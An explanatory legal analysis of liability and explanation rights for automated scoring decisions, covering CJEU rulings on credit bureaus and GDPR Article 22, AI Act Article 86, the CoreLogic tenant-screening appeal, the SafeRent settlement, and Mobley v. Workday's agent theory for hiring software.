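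The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that heard her next appeal saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

An expert appointed by that court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her own data, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

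The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, which must be concise and intelligible. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. The agency cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that the calculation is complicated. If it had made a different assessment from the one it showed CK, it had to explain that assessment and why the two results differed.

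The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. Petrov might then learn that her score would have been 655 without an unpaid debt of $2,300. This would help her far more than being given "serious delinquency" as the reason, because she would immediately see that the debt was not hers.

Such an explanation removes one problem at a time from the file, so it can overstate factors that lower a score only in combination. The agency also chooses which changes to mention. Petrov would still not know that 655 was high enough, because the cut-off was the lender's and the score's developer might never have seen it.

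People can check whether the data are true by using a more basic part of Article 15, which entitles them to see the personal data that a company holds about them. They do not have to prove that anyone made an automated decision. For someone like Petrov, whose problem is a false record, this may be the more valuable of the two rights.

The CJEU ruled that a company can no longer withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The court found that an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. Under this rule, SCHUFA could not justify its refusal to tell OQ its factors and weights by secrecy alone.

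It is better for a court to make this judgment than for the company that wants to keep the secret. But CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 victory when the CJEU ruled more than five years later, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

### Changes since the ruling

The German government proposed new rules on scoring in February 2024. They would have covered how scores are produced as well as how they are used, and would have barred bureaus from using some kinds of data, such as home addresses. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament passed the bill, so the bill lapsed. SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score that people can add up themselves from 12 published criteria, rather like Osei's scorecard. This makes a score much easier to explain, but does not affect how heavily a bank relies on it.

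Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In OQ's case, the CJEU relied on that prohibition and concluded that it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

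The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was more cautious. Its presidency's April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but proposed to clarify when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. The draft in the Council's June *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would let a company make a decision automatically even if a human could have made it.

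This clarification would help lenders more than bureaus. A bank could more easily argue that it needs automated refusals to handle loan applications. A bureau would have to rely on a contract between the applicant and someone else, and it is unclear whether it could. The ruling on scores would still apply, because the clarification concerns an exception to Article 22 and does not change the meaning of "decision". So would the right to an explanation, since it covers both lawful and unlawful automated decisions.

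The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own. That may take some time, given the more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package that the campaign group noyb analysed in *Ranking*. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

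### Article 86 and the lender's duty

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach to explanations. It covers decisions a deployer makes using the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the EU's legislators agreed a new timetable for the high-risk rules in May 2026.

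| | GDPR, after the two rulings | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains a bureau's score | The bureau, if the lender draws strongly on it | The lender, as deployer |
| Effect of real human judgment | Can remove the duty | Does not remove the duty |
| What the person learns | How the bureau used her data to reach the score | What part the AI system played, and the main elements of the decision |
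| Technology covered | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems only |

The main advantage of Article 86 is that it does not contain the word "solely". A bank must explain what the score contributed even if it insists that its loan officers think for themselves, so the applicant need not prove that the officers review applications in name only. She also gets an explanation from the company that set the cut-off. However, a simple scorecard whose points people chose by hand may not count as an AI system, although the GDPR would cover it.

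The disadvantage, which the CJEU identified in OQ's case, is that the lender generally does not know how the bureau calculated the score. The lender could tell Petrov her score, the cut-off, and that the score determined the outcome, but it could not tell her about the debt unless the developer had passed that information on. Lenders could demand this information when they buy scores, and Article 86 gives them some reason to.

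Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The bureau might therefore tell an applicant that it owes her no explanation under the GDPR because the lender did not draw strongly on the score, while the lender tells her that the bureau already owes her one. These answers contradict each other, but she would receive them in separate letters. Her safest course is to ask the bureau for the logic and data behind the score, ask the lender for the cut-off and the role of the score, and send both answers to the data protection authority if they conflict.

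## CoreLogic: a tenant-screening company and a landlord

In February 2026 the Second Circuit, the US federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, ruled that a tenant-screening company was not liable under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, for a landlord's refusal of a disabled man. The court held that the company had not caused the refusal, because the landlord had chosen what to screen for and what to do about the result. It considered who had been free to decide, whereas the European judges in the similar SCHUFA case considered how heavily a lender relied on a score.

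### The refusal in Windham

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), Carmen Arroyo asked in April 2016 to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her. He was in a nursing home because an accident the year before had left him unable to walk, talk or look after himself. WinnResidential, the national company that managed the building, checked his background with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE tool.

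The trial judge's 2023 decision in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut) describes how CoreLogic's CrimSAFE tool works. The tool searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records. The landlord first fills in a grid whose rows are 36 types of offence, which CoreLogic defines, and whose columns separate convictions from charges and felonies from lesser crimes. In each cell, the landlord enters how many years back the tool should look, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. CrimSAFE then reports only the records that fall within those limits.

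On April 26 the on-site property manager typed in Mikhail's details and received a report almost at once. The words "Record(s) Found" appeared under the heading "Lease Decision", with an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and to follow her building's screening policies. She couldn't verify this because she had no access to the records. CrimSAFE shows them to every user by default, but WinnResidential had restricted access to selected senior managers. One of its executives testified that leasing commissions might otherwise influence on-site staff. The manager told Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's telephone number on a sticky note.

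The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. Arroyo found this out only in December. She sent the Pennsylvania court her son's medical history, and in April 2017 the court told her the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail that June, ten days after a hearing at the state's human rights commission and 14 months after refusing him. It later settled the complaint for $50,000.

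This record was accurate, unlike the debt in Ana Petrov's file, but nobody had proved the charge. Three weeks before the refusal, the federal housing department had warned landlords that they could not justify a policy of excluding people for arrests that led to no conviction. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the warning on April 15 and told them that they were responsible for setting the criteria. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers, and ten days later WinnResidential turned Mikhail down over the charge.

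### Two disavowals

WinnResidential made one statement about the decision in its refusal letter and another in its answer to the human rights commission.

| | Who decided | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter, about CoreLogic | CoreLogic "did not make the decision" | CoreLogic is "unable to provide specific reasons" |
| Answer to the commission, about WinnResidential | WinnResidential, relying on CoreLogic's results | WinnResidential does "not know the facts behind the criminal background findings" |

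These statements are compatible. WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind the decision but never denied making it, and explained that it trusted CoreLogic's results. Someone who read both documents would know whom to blame for the refusal but not what Mikhail was supposed to have done, and the letter did not reach Arroyo.

WinnResidential's answer was also misleading. The regional manager who signed it testified that the company had a way to get the details, and its executives could open the full record. The Second Circuit writes that Arroyo learned of the charge from WinnResidential in December 2016, which was before the company told the commission that it didn't know the facts. In the National Housing Law Project's *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), Arroyo's lawyers maintain that nobody at WinnResidential ever reviewed the full record. Both accounts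 can be true only if the company learned of the charge without reviewing that record.

Checking would not have taken much work. In 2018 CrimSAFE found disqualifying records in 762 searches for WinnResidential, about 2.2% of its applicants. That is roughly three per working day for a company with more than 120,000 apartments.

Under the contract between the two companies, WinnResidential was solely responsible for using the reports lawfully, and CoreLogic was not its agent. Arroyo's lawyers doubted the claim about agency but did not base their case on it, whereas agency is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit about hiring software. The trial judge also treated the letter's statement that CoreLogic "did not make the decision" as evidence that landlords knew the decision was theirs. This seems weak evidence, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires that statement even in letters from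 a landlord who followed every report blindly.

### Proximate cause and the "first step"

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit that had helped her, sued CoreLogic in 2018. Their main claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group disproportionately without a good enough reason. They argued that screening by criminal record does this to Black and Hispanic applicants, who are arrested and imprisoned at higher rates.

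The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. CoreLogic does not rent out homes, so the claim against it depended on the quoted phrase. After a ten-day trial, Judge Vanessa Bryant ruled in July 2023 that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic.

The Second Circuit rejected that framing. The Act excludes no class of defendant, and the judges pointed out that banks, local governments and estate agents can all be liable without being landlords. But a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's practice was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. The judges read Bryant's findings as a decision that Arroyo had not proved this, and they agreed with her.

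CoreLogic's report was a cause in the everyday sense, since the manager would have had no criminal record to act on without it, but legal liability requires more. In *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), the Supreme Court held that there must be a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury, and that foreseeable harm alone is not enough. Liability does not normally extend past the first step in the chain of consequences. The Court reasoned that a wrong in the housing market affects the whole economy, and that Congress did not mean to compensate everyone affected.

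In Mikhail's case, the judges treated CoreLogic's conduct as supplying the tool. WinnResidential then chose which records to look for, who could see them, what message would appear, whether to investigate further and whether to accept the applicant. The refusal came only after WinnResidential had made these choices.

Arroyo argued that CoreLogic had at least made housing harder to obtain. The judges answered that many people do that. She also argued that CoreLogic could have stopped reporting old convictions and unproven charges. The judges replied that federal law lets it report charges less than seven years old, and that giving a landlord this information does not in itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

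Arroyo's strongest argument came from employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made complaints about him, and an executive relied on those complaints when she fired him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable, because the executive's own judgment did not automatically break the link between the supervisors' bias and the dismissal. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory. Arroyo's lawyers thought their case was stronger, since the executive in *Staub* had at least reviewed the employee's file. The Second Circuit held that the theory covers a decision-maker who acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else's purposes, but WinnResidential had applied its own policies.

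The ruling is limited because the judges emphasised that the information was accurate, that WinnResidential had decided which records were relevant, and that CoreLogic had told WinnResidential to apply its own policies. They also treated proximate cause as a question of fact, so an appeals court would overturn a trial judge's finding only for clear error. A company that sends false records or applies its own criteria might therefore lose. The judges also did not decide whether WinnResidential's criteria unlawfully harmed Hispanic applicants. The summary in Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* attributes the outcome to the fact that CoreLogic did not make the housing decision. This is too simple, because the judges accepted that a company can be liable without making the decision.

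Future defendants will probably prefer a broader reading. Nearly every screening report leaves the landlord free to accept the applicant. If that freedom always counts as another step, few developers of screening tools could be liable for a refusal.

### What the manager could not see

The federal government, which was not a party to the case, had urged the Second Circuit in November 2023 to overturn Bryant's decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* compares tenant screening to home insurance. In 1992 another appeals court held that the Act covers insurers who refuse to insure homes in certain areas, because people who can't get insurance can't get a mortgage, so they can't buy a house. The insurers were covered even though lenders were free to stop requiring insurance. The department argued that a clean screening report has likewise become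 a condition of renting in many places.

It conceded that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant, but did not think it should be decisive. It pointed out that CoreLogic's product would be worth little if it did not influence landlords. It suggested that the trial court look at how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's results and how CoreLogic advertised the tool. This is close to the European test of whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score. The Second Circuit decided the case without any such figures.

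The comparison with insurance has a weakness, however. An insurer refuses people under its own rules, while CoreLogic was applying WinnResidential's.

Arroyo's lawyers had evidence that in August 2015 CoreLogic advertised CrimSAFE as a tool with which "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". One witness described the phrase "Records found" as "a soft way of saying 'you're declined.'" In their reply brief, the National Housing Law Project (2024) and the other lawyers conceded that merely fetching records might be a clerical task, but argued that CrimSAFE went further by interpreting a particular person's records and reporting whether he met the landlord's criteria.

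CoreLogic (2024) responded to the lawsuit by stressing that the tool mainly filters records out, which helps people get accepted. Evidence at trial supported this, showing that an unfiltered search found records for 14% of a pool of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported them for only 6% of the same pool. For the other 8%, the filter removed records that staff might have held against them. It did not help the 6% whose records were still reported, and WinnResidential's on-site staff could not see what those applicants had done.

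Arroyo's lawyers blamed CoreLogic for keeping the records from the manager. The judges replied, correctly, that the manager's employer, WinnResidential, had switched off her access. That decision made her a reviewer in name only.

But her limited view shows a problem with how the judges counted steps. They started from the day CoreLogic supplied the tool, so all of WinnResidential's choices came afterwards. They could just as well have started from when CrimSAFE produced its report on Mikhail. By then WinnResidential had already chosen the offences, the number of years, the message and the people who could see the records. Only the decision on his application remained, and the manager had almost nothing to base it on. CrimSAFE did not prevent landlords from assessing each candidate, as the judges wrote, but nobody at WinnResidential seems to have assessed Mikhail before refusing him.

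The judges also gave a better reason for the result, which is that the policy was WinnResidential's. The manager may well have just applied a rule she was given, but it came from her own executives. If liability depends on who wrote the rule, the number of steps between the report and the refusal matters much less.

CoreLogic did write part of the rule, though. When Bryant sent the case to trial in 2020, she thought a court could reasonably find CoreLogic to be a proximate cause. According to the Department of Justice, she noted that CrimSAFE put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding some drivers. CoreLogic also gave occasional advice. In a summary for a January 2019 meeting with WinnResidential, it listed the landlord's current settings and suggested "possibly" increasing them if crime was a problem at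 its properties. Bryant nevertheless found that landlords chose how far back to look without significant input from CoreLogic.

None of this appears to have affected Mikhail, whose shoplifting charge was the kind of record WinnResidential had asked for. An applicant rejected over a traffic accident would have a better case against the developer.

### The request for the file

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, CoreLogic must have proof of identity before it shows anyone a file. Mikhail could not request his file, so his mother requested it as his court-appointed conservator. CoreLogic's staff told her she needed a power of attorney from him, which he was not capable of giving. In November 2016, after its lawyers reviewed the matter, the company agreed to accept her conservatorship certificate if the court's seal was visible, but the seal wasn't visible on the copy she sent.

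Bryant awarded Mikhail $1,000 in statutory damages and $3,000 in punitive damages because CoreLogic had demanded an impossible document for several months. The Second Circuit reversed this award too. Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after learning what was wrong, so she could not show that the earlier demand had kept the file from her.

The delay still mattered. The judges acknowledged in a footnote that the file would have let Arroyo get the charge dismissed sooner. WinnResidential had sent her to CoreLogic for the reason, but she tried for months without getting it.

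The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim on behalf of Black applicants failed for a separate reason. The judges held that an organisation does not gain the right to sue a company by spending money to oppose it.

### *Louis v. SafeRent*

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, now called SafeRent Solutions, faced a lawsuit in Massachusetts under its new name over a score it had designed itself. Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for an apartment in 2021 and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to Insurance Journal's *Suit Claiming Racial, Income Bias in Rental Algorithm Settled for $2.2 Million* (2024). WinnResidential's letter had described the same company's role in the opposite way.

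The plaintiffs alleged that the SafeRent Score disproportionately harmed people with publicly funded housing vouchers, including Black and Hispanic applicants, according to their law firm, Cohen Milstein (2024). A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center (2024) criticised the score for using information that had been tested only for predicting whether people repay credit, with no evidence that it predicts whether they pay rent. The objection seems especially strong for voucher holders, since the government pays part of their rent.

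SafeRent asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that landlords, not SafeRent, made the final decision. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the Department of Justice again took the applicants' side and argued that the company could be accountable because its algorithm played a role in access to housing. In July 2023, six days after Bryant's decision in Connecticut, the Massachusetts judge let those claims proceed. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Bryant had heard ten days of evidence while the Massachusetts judge was ruling only on the allegations.

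The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) defines a class that includes voucher holders who failed to get housing in the state because of their SafeRent Score. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for a voucher holder, or a recommendation to accept or decline based on such a score. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. An outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score SafeRent develops.

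The certification makes it easy to trace why a voucher holder was scored anyway, because either the landlord certified something false or SafeRent did not ask for the certification.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score caused the refusals. If Louis sued in Connecticut today, SafeRent would argue that the landlord's final choice put the refusal beyond the first step. She could answer that the landlord had merely passed on SafeRent's judgment, which is what the Second Circuit found missing in Arroyo's case. Her argument would be strong if the landlord routinely followed the score, but she would need the landlord's records to prove that it did.

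## Workday: a hiring-software company as the employer's agent

A federal judge in San Francisco has let job applicants sue Workday, which sells personnel software, as the legal agent of the employers that turned them down. A legal agent is a person or company that performs a function another has delegated to it, and it can owe legal duties of its own in doing so. CoreLogic escaped liability because its customer had made the decision. Workday says its customers also make their own decisions, but federal employment law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, so applicants have another basis for suing the developer. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

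### From application to rejection

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and got none of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He would follow a link from an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn to a Workday page on the employer's website, where he opened an account and uploaded his CV. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, which he says people with depression tend to do worse on. Workday's tools then allegedly recommended or rejected him, and only applicants who passed this screening could advance.

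Hewlett Packard turned him down for a position whose requirements allegedly matched the contract job he was already doing there. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

An email at that hour suggests that nobody read his application, but it doesn't show whose rule he failed. If an employer sets the software to refuse everyone without a particular licence, the refusal will be just as quick. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 partly because he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's algorithms or both, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

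The case now concerns three main features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the CV and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday maintains that its AI cannot reject anyone without some involvement from the employer.

A ranking can have much the same effect as a rejection. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read only the 40 files with the best ratings. The recruiter never considers the other 460 applicants, even though nobody has rejected them.

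### Finding workers and screening them

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but none of the employers. His main claims rest on three federal statutes against discrimination by race, age and disability. All three apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statutes, told Lin that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of employers, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. In July 2024 she accepted only the argument that Workday was an agent.

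The law defines an employment agency as one that regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer" or to procure jobs for workers. Lin took "procure" to mean "find". Mobley had found the vacancies himself and had alleged no facts showing that Workday recruited candidates, so she dismissed for good the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Fetch, which does suggest people for vacancies, became part of the case only a year later.

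The agency theory relies on each statute's definition of an employer, which covers a business above a certain size and "any agent" of that business. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She cited a 1982 appeals court decision, *Spirt*, which held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

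Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. The court read the word "agent" as making employers liable for their agents without making the agents liable too. Lin replied that Workday had raised the point too late and that the reasons behind *Miller* did not apply to Workday. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and it thought employers controlled their supervisors closely enough that suing the employer would be enough. Workday is a large company, and its customers allegedly do not control it closely.

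Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the employer didn't know and the vendor couldn't be held liable as its agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable. This differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because the vendor is obviously at fault and only the definition of "employer" would protect it.

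Lin did not suggest that every software company is an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, however, allegedly do more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way".

The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know that its tool affects groups unequally without intending that result. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, which require no intent, to proceed. Mobley's best evidence of an unequal effect was his own record of rejections by employers in many industries that all used Workday. The strength of that evidence depends on how often applicants normally succeed. If each application has a 5% chance, the probability that someone who faces no discrimination will fail 100 times in a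 row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the chance is 2%, the probability is about 13%. His record was enough to let the case continue, but it would not prove much at a trial.

### The theory after *Loper Bright*

Two weeks before Lin's ruling, the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* that courts must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to federal agencies. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that these changes do not undermine the agency theory, because it never depended on the EEOC.

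The employment statutes do not define "agent". In *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled meaning in common law normally keeps that meaning. Chang takes the meaning from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law. It requires that

- the principal (here, the employer) agrees to the arrangement,
- the agent acts on the principal's behalf,
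- the agent is subject to the principal's control, and
- the agent agrees too, or simply does the work.

Chang thinks *Loper Bright* strengthens the theory because it requires judges to look for a statute's best meaning using the ordinary tools of interpretation. This seems right, because Lin began with the words "any agent" and did not defer to the EEOC.

The age claim is more vulnerable. Workday argues that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims, and two other federal appeals courts have agreed. Lin had relied on a 2017 decision in favour of applicants. Workday says that decision rested on deference to the EEOC, but Lin answered that it did not. In March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

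Control is the hardest of the four requirements to satisfy, because an employer cannot inspect how Workday's model scores people, let alone direct it. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. The employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule them or end the contract.

But a company can do most of this with a spreadsheet too, so this kind of control does not distinguish an agent from a tool. It is also in tension with Lin's answer to *Miller*, because the plaintiffs need employers to have enough control over Workday to make it their agent, but not so much that suing Workday becomes redundant. Both could be true, since a customer can be free to cancel a service without supervising it from day to day, but Workday will probably still argue that they conflict.

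Chang uses "decisional weight" to determine whether a vendor is an agent. A vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. Chang places Eightfold lower on this scale because it only makes recommendations. As with the EU court's similar test for credit scores, the answer could vary by customer, so Workday might be an agent for one employer but only a toolmaker for another.

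Chang also points to California regulations from October 2025, which define an agent to include anyone who uses an automated system to perform a traditional function of an employer. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers is weaker evidence than Chang believes. Chang considers it strong because the three drafted their texts independently, but the regulators finished their text, and the lawyers their latest complaint, after Lin had ruled.

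Chang argues that staffing agencies have operated under such liability for decades, in response to the objection that it would cripple the software industry. Vendors and employers can also use their contracts to divide the cost, though a vendor with thousands of customers may find it hard to estimate the risk.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

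Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin thought that someone with a "low" skills match might belong. She excluded people whom the software had screened only by the employer's own criteria, because in those cases the software would be no different from the spreadsheet.

The order was a limited victory for the plaintiffs. They needed little more than plausible allegations at this stage, and the order only allowed the court to notify people who might want to join. Workday had warned that applicants rejected through its software had submitted 1.1 billion applications during the period. Chang presents this figure as the size of the collective, but it is a count of applications, not people, and includes many that may fall outside Lin's definition. In July 2025 Lin added applicants whom Spotlight and Fetch had assessed. Workday had objected that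 these features came from HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024, and used different algorithms, but Lin left that argument for later, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs also added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. An early version of this part of the case failed in 2024 because Mobley accused Workday of helping employers to discriminate but did not identify any employer that did so. In June 2026 Lin allowed a different claim, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, because the California Supreme Court held in *Raines* (2023) that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the Act regulates. Applicants can therefore pursue this claim without first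 proving that a particular employer broke the law.

Workday also argued that California law did not cover these applications. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" because it would apparently subject a California company to the laws of all fifty states. She let the claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She struck out a further theory, that Workday was liable for using the tools to choose its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

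On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The company called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). BIN 1230 in Columbus reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that a hearing on the classes is due in March 2027.

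### Bias tests and applicants' records

Workday has tested its software for bias, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on May 29, 2026 that attorney-client privilege allows it to withhold the results from the plaintiffs. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday told her that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were run to help them give legal advice and that no regulator had received the results. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday mentions its testing in a published "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that a company does not give up the privilege merely by saying outside court that it runs tests.

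Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. A developer that follows this advice can tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep a bad result from the people affected. One argument for allowing this is that a company might not test at all if the results could be used against it. But the secrecy is much easier to defend if applicants can get the data to run their own tests.

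The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, and Beeler refused that request too. A party has to produce only documents within its control, which she took to mean documents it has a legal right to obtain on demand. Workday hosts the data, but its standard contract gives the customer "all right, title and interest" in them, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract lets Workday release data under a court order. A year earlier, Lin had mentioned this exception as one reason to think Workday could identify people to notify, but Beeler did not think it amounted to control. The result is rather circular, because Workday needs an order to release the data and cannot get one while it lacks the right to release them.

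Some of the third parties that the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

She did order Workday to hand over its own workforce reports and federal contracting compliance documents. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so these documents could show what the company knew about the tools' effects. They are a poor substitute for the scores that applicants to other employers received.

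The missing data matter because figures on who got an interview cannot show where a disparity began. Suppose two hypothetical employers each have 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over, and both interview only people whom the software rates "good" or "strong".

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A: rated good or strong | 500 | 300 |
| Employer A: interviewed | 100 | 60 |
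| Employer B: rated good or strong | 400 | 400 |
| Employer B: interviewed | 100 | 60 |

Both employers interview 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones. At Employer A, recruiters choose one in five of the well-rated applicants from each age group, so the gap comes from the ratings. At Employer B, both age groups are rated equally well, and the recruiters prefer younger people. An applicant would have a case against Workday at Employer A but hardly any case at Employer B. The applicant could tell the two situations apart only by seeing ratings and ages together. Even at Employer A, Workday could argue that the older applicants' skills matched the job less well.

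The plaintiffs may have to collect such records from employers one at a time, and the classes they propose cover hundreds of employers over six years.

### Delegating a decision and supplying information

By Lin's reasoning, most of CoreLogic's work would resemble the spreadsheet, because CoreLogic was applying the landlord's own criteria. SafeRent's tenant score would be closer to Candidate Skills Match, because both use the developer's model to rate the applicant.

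The Second Circuit asked whether CoreLogic had proximately caused the refusal, whereas Lin asked what employers had delegated to Workday. She also treated the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms as an injury in itself. An applicant seeking a court order to stop the practice therefore need not show that they would have got the job, although one seeking damages may have to. This makes the employer's final choice less of an obstacle to a claim against Workday than the landlord's was to the claim against CoreLogic. However, the Second Circuit was reviewing a judgment reached after a trial, while Lin has ruled only on allegations and a limited early record. If evidence showed that employers chose all the criteria, Workday's legal position would be much closer to CoreLogic's.

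Workday emphasises that each customer turns on the features and configures them. This only weakly supports its position, because turning on a tool that rates applicants is how an employer would delegate the rating. It also helps show that the employer agreed, which is the first requirement of agency.

The employer's control over the settings matters more. The judgment is the employer's if it lists the qualifications it wants and the software checks for them, but if it can only turn the rating on or off, Workday's model determines what a good match is. Some settings would fall between the two, such as letting the employer choose the skills while Workday's model determines which phrases in a CV count as evidence of them.

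Default settings could matter as much. If the software listed applicants from best to worst match unless a recruiter changed the order, Workday would have chosen the order for every employer that kept the default. The plaintiffs could then point to one practice shared by many employers, which they need for a group lawsuit. If every employer had chosen its own settings, Workday would have a better argument for separate cases and a better defence in each.

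Workday has acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features, so the plaintiffs can get that information from Workday. They will probably need the employers' records to find out how often recruiters opened a file marked "low".

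## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the doctors who sign denials

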